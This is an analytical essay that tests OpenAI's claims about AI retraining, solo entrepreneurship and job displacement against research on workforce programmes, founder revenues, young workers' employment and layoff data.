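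Nayak also cited a survey in which over 70% of business leaders said they would prefer an applicant who had worked with AI to one who had a longer career but hadn't. Their answers may differ from how they actually hire.

### What is known about retraining

Simo conceded in her post that retraining programmes "have a mixed record, and haven't always led to better jobs or higher wages". She said OpenAI had studied what worked and would do things differently by having employers help decide what to teach and having learners practise instead of clicking through slides.

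The research supports her concession. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) reports the largest test of the US government's own system, a randomized trial in 28 local areas. Some job seekers got only basic services, some also got individual help from staff, and some were offered money for training on top of that. Over the first 15 months, the individual help raised earnings, but the offer of training money did not. People in the other groups could find training elsewhere, which weakens the comparison, and 15 months is early to judge courses that can themselves take months. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a lack of courses is the main problem.

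Sectoral programmes do much better. They train people for specific jobs in one industry, such as IT support or health care, and work closely with the employers who hire for them. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Katz and colleagues reviewed the randomized trials and found that participants' earnings rose by 12% to 34%. The gains came mainly from moving people into better-paid occupations and industries, and less from getting more of them into work.

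So Simo was right to put employers at the centre, and OpenAI itself recommended sectoral partnerships in its October 2025 proposals. But those programmes also screen applicants, teach an occupation for months, coach people in how to behave at an interview and at work, and help with problems such as childcare that make people drop out. Year Up, one of the best known, gives young adults about six months of classes and then a six-month internship. OpenAI's version has the employers' advice and the practice, but it doesn't teach an occupation. A warehouse worker who completes AI Foundations learns to write better prompts, but she still needs another route into a better-paid line of work, which the Jobs Platform was supposed to provide.

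The most relevant study for Simo's plan is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a 2025 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Hyman and colleagues used records of more than 1.6 million spells in federally funded job programmes between 2012 and 2023 to compare people who trained with similar people who only got help searching for a job. Workers from occupations that AI is likely to affect gained from training, but about 25% less than other workers.

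Their second finding is awkward for OpenAI. Among these exposed workers, the pay gain from training was 29% smaller for those who trained for AI-intensive occupations than for those who chose more general training. The study wasn't randomized, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records don't show, and most of the data predate ChatGPT. Training for an AI-intensive occupation is also a bigger step than learning to use a chatbot in your current job. But the study doesn't support the idea that moving towards AI is a displaced worker's best option.

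### Selling the cure

The day after Simo's post, Fortune pointed out that ChatGPT had partly caused the disruption OpenAI was offering to relieve. *OpenAI Gets Into Job Placement While The Job Market Crashes* (2025) made the same complaint in its title, and noted that LinkedIn had used much the same language about opportunity when it launched its tool for recruiters in 2008. LinkedIn later bought a training company, so combining courses with job matching isn't new either.

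OpenAI replies that the change is coming anyway. Nayak acknowledged to Congress that some jobs will go away and said, "The responsible response is not denial—it is preparation." She also argued that AI mostly helps people do more in their existing roles. This is a good enough defence of offering free courses. A company that causes a problem should help with it, and OpenAI's mixed motives don't leave a worker who learns something useful any worse off.

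The conflict of interest matters more for what the courses teach. Of the 14 courses on the Academy's list in September 2026, 13 focus on an OpenAI product, and the other teaches managers how to get their organization to adopt AI. In June OpenAI wrote that it views "learning as part of deployment". A person who takes these courses becomes a better user of ChatGPT and Codex, which is good for OpenAI whether or not she finds a better job, and OpenAI has no obligation to find out if she does. OpenAI could answer most of the criticism by publishing the pay and employment of certificate holders next to those of similar applicants who didn't get a place.

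## Starting a business and the wider effect of AI on jobs

In her July 2025 essay, Simo also wrote that AI lets people "turn ideas into income" without an employer, whatever their age, credentials or postcode. One person, she argued, can now plan, build and market a product without funding or coding knowledge. She wrote that starting a small business in the US costs about $30,000 on average, more than most would-be founders can raise. She also cited a 2024 report from Shopify, which sells software for online shops, showing that solo founders using AI launched 70% faster than those without it. Her last example was her nine-year-old daughter, who she said used AI tools to build a website for planning children's birthday parties in one weekend and started taking on "clients".

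### The $30,000 and the 70%

Simo gives no source for the $30,000. Even if the number is right, an average is a poor guide to what most founders need. If nine founders spend $3,000 each on online shops and one spends $273,000 on a restaurant, the average is $30,000, ten times what most of them needed. In Shopify's data, 53% of founders started with less than $5,000. Shopify's customers aren't typical of all small businesses, but they are close to the one-person ventures Simo had in mind. London Business School describes research by Bryan Stroube and Gary Dushnitsky on platforms like Shopify, which let people start an online business for a few hundred dollars with little or no coding. So these platforms had already removed part of the barrier she describes without AI.

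The 70% figure is harder to trace because no Shopify report containing it seems to be publicly available. The closest match is an article by Shopify (2024) based on a survey of 13,337 merchants. Half of them planned to use AI to write content that year, but the article doesn't cover how fast anyone launched. The claim is also ambiguous. A launch that would have taken ten weeks could take three if "70% faster" means 70% less time, or about six if it means 1.7 times the speed.

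A survey from the small-business lender Clarify Capital is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Baynes's *How AI-Powered Solo Founders Are Rewriting the Rules of Small Business* reports that 31% of "AI-first" founders launched sooner than they had expected, compared with 19% of founders who didn't use AI. But early adopters may be quicker at most things anyway.

Launching a business doesn't guarantee a living. To earn one, a founder needs enough customers to pay more than the business costs to run, month after month. Simo's nine-year-old daughter had a website and "clients", but the essay doesn't mention anyone paying, and she didn't need to support herself.

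### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

The most direct evidence on earnings comes from a five-month randomized trial with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of the entrepreneurs an AI business assistant running on GPT-4. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they report no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

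The difference seems to come from which advice the owners acted on, not from what they asked or what the assistant told them. Suppose the assistant tells two café owners to cut prices, advertise more or find a cheaper supplier. One knows that her customers come because she is quick, so she keeps her prices and changes supplier. The other doesn't know to ignore the advice about prices, so he cuts them and sells the same number of coffees for less.

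This weakens Simo's argument more than a failure to help would. Elsewhere in her essay she praises her business coach, Katia, and says everyone needs a "Katia in their pocket". A good coach can talk a client out of a bad idea, but the Kenyan assistant apparently didn't do that for the people who most needed it. The result is also the reverse of what happens in writing tasks, where AI helps the less able most.

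GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might ask an owner more probing questions before giving advice. Other evidence is limited. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, describes AI as both "empowering" and "entrapping" founders, and criticizes the literature as scattered studies of separate outcomes such as idea quality or overconfidence.

### More software, no more use

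Simo's point about coding has better but limited support. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared their later work. With all the AI tools together, developers saved 180% more changes to their code but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure leaves out the most autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves.

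The researchers attribute the drop-off to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing the code and deciding whether it is ready. If writing the code takes two weeks of a ten-week project, a tool that writes it instantly still leaves eight weeks of work.

These developers could already program, whereas Simo was writing about people who can't. The gain for them might be much larger, since they go from making no software to making some. The study's figures from four app marketplaces include apps by newcomers, and the number of new apps has multiplied since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of them fail to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people just haven't found them yet, but either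 would make it hard to live off an app.

### What new founders earn

Americans are starting more businesses. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), written for the payments company Stripe, finds that applications to register a business have climbed since late 2024, while applications that the Census Bureau thinks likely to lead to hiring have stayed roughly flat. So the growth is mostly in people working for themselves. Among new businesses on Stripe, the share that reached $1 million in revenue within a year was about 30% higher for those that joined in 2025 than for those that joined in 2023. Stripe can't separate solo founders from employers in that figure.

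Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that companies set up by one person through Stripe's incorporation service, Atlas, had 23% lower median revenue in their first six months in 2025 than the year before, while revenue at the top decile rose by 19%. Top-decile founders made 61 times as much as the median founder, up from 34 times four years earlier.

A falling median doesn't mean that anyone earned less. If AI makes it easy to incorporate half-formed ideas, the sample will include more of them. Among companies incorporated in 2022 and 2023, those with products built around AI had almost twice the revenue of the others after two years. This advantage started around the middle of the distribution, so it wasn't limited to the top companies. But Carey only counted companies with at least two years of revenue data, which may leave out many that failed.

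Fortune (2026) cites 2022 Census data showing 29.8 million US businesses without employees, with combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion. That averages about $57,000 each before expenses, and the biggest earners pull the average up. It is too early to know how many of the latest businesses will last, because one founded in early 2025 is less than two years old. OpenAI started a ChatGPT programme for small businesses on 21 July 2026, according to its *AI Adoption* news page. OpenAI would learn more by tracking what those businesses earn than how fast they launch.

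### What "exposed" means

Simo forecasts that companies "will hire fewer people" while many new jobs appear. These changes would affect more people than the chance to start a business, because most people will keep working for somebody else.

Researchers looking for signs of this usually start by ranking occupations by how "exposed" they are to AI. They break each occupation down into tasks and estimate which ones a language model could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper spends 70% of her time on such tasks, her job is 70% exposed. Exposure measures what the technology can do, and employment may rise or fall. Richmond (2026) points out in *The AI jobs transition framework* that court reporters rank near the top on some measures, but the law in most US jurisdictions still requires a person to certify the transcript.

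A second kind of measure uses records of what people ask chatbots to do. It can separate jobs where people mostly hand tasks to AI from jobs where they mostly work alongside it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence for Simo's gloomier prediction comes from ADP, a large American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and looked at workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025, this gap was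 15%.

Experienced workers show no such gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off, and base pay barely changed. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to support their work.

The 19% overstates the number of jobs lost if some young people moved to less exposed fields. A graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one in a less exposed field lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed one, and both changes widen the gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms is a plainer measure. It was about 2% below its 2022 level, while employment in every older group had grown.

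Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker divergence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in a shorter summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI looks like a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

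### Why a Danish study finds almost nothing

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to government records of pay and hours. They compared changes in earnings and hours at workplaces and among workers that took up chatbots with changes among those that didn't. They found no effect on either measure, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Workers did take on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and some adopters moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

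The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Danish results run to about the end of 2024, before AI agents spread, while the American data run 18 months longer. Both find that pay has barely moved. They also measure different things. A comparison between workplaces won't detect a drop in trainee hiring if it happens at every firm in an industry, including those that don't use AI. And a study of pay slips can't easily detect people who were never hired.

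Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Danish researchers also found no effect in early-career jobs in an earlier version of their paper. Denmark has a different labour market, and the American panel consists of surviving, mostly larger firms. The Danish comparison is the better guide to how adopting chatbots affected workers in the first two years, but the ADP data are more relevant to whether American graduates can find a first job in 2026.

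### Layoffs and unemployment in late 2026

National figures don't show mass unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the US unemployment rate at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The total number of jobs fell by 6,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, says the rate fell for the wrong reason, because people left the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. But frustrated job seekers giving up doesn't seem to explain November's fall, since the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job also dropped that month, by 547,000.

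The evidence from announced layoffs is more mixed. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) counts 75,321 job cuts in November, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 28% of them, and the consultancy that counted the cuts noted that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of the year, 160% more than a year earlier and 21% of the total.

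Total job cuts were down 41% on 2025, but that is weak evidence against an AI effect, because more than half of the fall comes from government, which had cut jobs on a huge scale the year before. The count of cuts attributed to AI is also imperfect. It records announcements, some of which cover several years, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030. Companies may also cite AI because it sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. And if employers mainly respond to AI by not hiring, layoff figures will miss most of the effect.

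The monthly jobs report has no separate figure for new graduates. The ADP numbers for 22- to 25-year-olds are a rough substitute, although they include people who never went to college.

### OpenAI's map of 921 occupations

In April 2026, OpenAI published its own attempt to predict which jobs AI will change first. Richmond sorts 921 US occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether the job still needs a person, and whether demand will grow enough to make up for the labour saved. The examples below come from OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

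| Path | Share of US jobs | Reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of the work, people aren't essential, and demand won't grow enough | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Reorganize | 24% | People remain essential, but each can do more and demand won't keep up | Lawyers, accountants, teachers, software developers |
| Grow with AI | 12% | Lower costs bring in enough new customers | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, financial advisers |
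| Less immediate change | 46% | AI can do little of the core work, or the signs don't point one way | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

Whether AI cuts or adds jobs depends largely on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose 100 people handle 1,000 cases a week, ten each. AI lets each of them handle 11, and the price falls by 10%. If customers then buy 4% more, there are 1,040 cases and the firm needs about 95 people. If they buy 15% more, there are 1,150 cases and it needs about 105.

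Nobody has measured that response for most occupations, so Richmond had a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimate it from a description of each job. Richmond calls the results rough indicators. They roughly match published estimates for a few occupations, such as care work. But they put demand for software among the most responsive of all, which under the framework's rules should place software developers in the group that grows. OpenAI's summary lists them under "reorganize" instead.

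Richmond then checks the map against ChatGPT use in late 2025, which was much higher in the jobs at risk than in those facing less immediate change. This check is weaker than it sounds because, by her measure, usage was almost the same in the jobs at highest risk (23.8% of task time) as in the jobs that should grow (22.7%). Usage helps distinguish jobs where AI is useful from jobs where it isn't, but it is almost no help in predicting which of them will shrink.

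Unemployment doesn't yet match the framework's groupings either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, it rose by 0.3 percentage points among workers in the high-risk group and by 0.6 points in the group with the least expected change. OpenAI says the four shares are not forecasts of job losses. The framework gives no dates and leaves out most knock-on effects on wages and other occupations. It also can't be used to test Simo's promise of "many new jobs" if those jobs are in new occupations, because all 921 occupations it covers already exist.

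Simo suggests that AI will save people from having to hire a tutor. According to OpenAI's summary, cheaper tutoring will lead more families to pay for it, so the number of tutors could rise. Both could happen if AI tutors replace some lessons and help human tutors offer others at lower prices. Tutors' job prospects would then depend on which effect is larger.

### Do the gains reach the people who lose?

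The best case for Simo's view starts with a 23-year-old who can't get a first job. Ten years ago she would have needed savings or a programmer to start a business, but now she can start one with an AI subscription. According to Carey, the number of solo founders making over $100,000 a year has risen by a third since 2022. Products built around AI seem to help founders in the upper half of the field, including those well below the top. If she would rather have a job, she can look for one while unemployment is low and most occupations aren't shrinking. She also gains as a customer whenever AI makes advice or lessons cheaper.

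However, the gains keep going to people who already had an advantage. In Kenya, they went to owners whose businesses were already doing well. On Stripe Atlas, revenue rose for the top companies while the median fell. In the payroll data, employment fell for beginners but not for experienced workers. Many founders learn in a first job what customers will pay for, so someone who can't get one starts a business knowing less. The new solo firms also won't hire many of the people larger companies turn away, because most of these firms don't plan to hire anyone.

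The evidence so far fits this second account better, but there is a large gap in it. ADP's payroll records cover only employees, so a young programmer who starts a company instead of looking for a job is missing from the data, just like one who gave up after sending 300 applications. Simo's argument depends on how many there are of each.
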